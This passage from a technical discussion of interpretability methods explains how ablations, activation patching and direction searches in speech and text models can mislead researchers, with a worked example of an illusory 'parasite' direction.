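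Removing shared features also didn't make the answers more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". A researcher who counted only how many answers changed could mistake a general push towards "False" for control over truthfulness. The same problem could arise in a speaker-verification model if an intervention made it reject every pair of voices.

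### Artificial activations

An intervention can create activations that the model never produces from real recordings. Suppose a component's output always lies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Setting it to 0 is meant to remove its contribution, but the next layer may respond to 0 as an extreme signal. Setting it to 5 would remove the differences between recordings while staying in the usual range. Value zeroing and the ablations by Glazer and colleagues both use zeros, so repeating them with averages would show whether the results depend on that choice.

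When Aparin and colleagues steered Whisper by shifting the same 100 features three times as far, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 98.4%. The stronger intervention would have looked like a success on the non-speech recordings alone. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every output remained a valid "True" or "False". For a speech recogniser, the corresponding check is the word error rate on ordinary recordings, because a fluent transcript can still be wrong.

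Patching in activations from a real recording doesn't fully solve the problem. Frame 30 may contain a vowel in one recording and silence in the other, so the patch changes the sound and its timing as well as the property of interest. Synthesised pairs that differ in one word and have the same timing elsewhere would make a cleaner comparison. Even then, a patched layer may receive a mix of information from the two recordings that no single recording would produce.

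### Effects through unintended pathways

Some methods search for a direction in which an intervention has the effect the researcher expects. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that such a search can succeed by joining two directions that are unrelated in the model. Their example is a text model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They imagine adding a number that records whether the subject is "man" or "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

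Suppose the added number *g* is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model writes a plural verb whenever *n*, the number in the other direction, is above 0. Both subjects are singular, with *n* = −0.2. A search might choose the direction halfway between the two, which has the value

*u* = (*g* + *n*) / √2

The component along *u* is −1.2/√2 for "man" and 0.8/√2 for "woman". Copying the second value into the first sentence, and leaving everything at right angles to *u* unchanged, adds 1 to both *g* and *n*. This gives *g* = 0 and *n* = 0.8, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". It looks as though the model uses gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, although *g* has no effect on any output.

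Sutter and colleagues also found such directions in pretrained language models when testing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A search for a direction that carries gender or accent in a speech recogniser could fail in the same way, since these properties are easy to decode and many other directions affect the transcript. In the example, changing *g* alone from −1 to +1 leaves the verb singular, which exposes the error. In a real model, the researcher would first have to separate the part of the direction that distinguishes the inputs from the part that changes the output, then test each alone.
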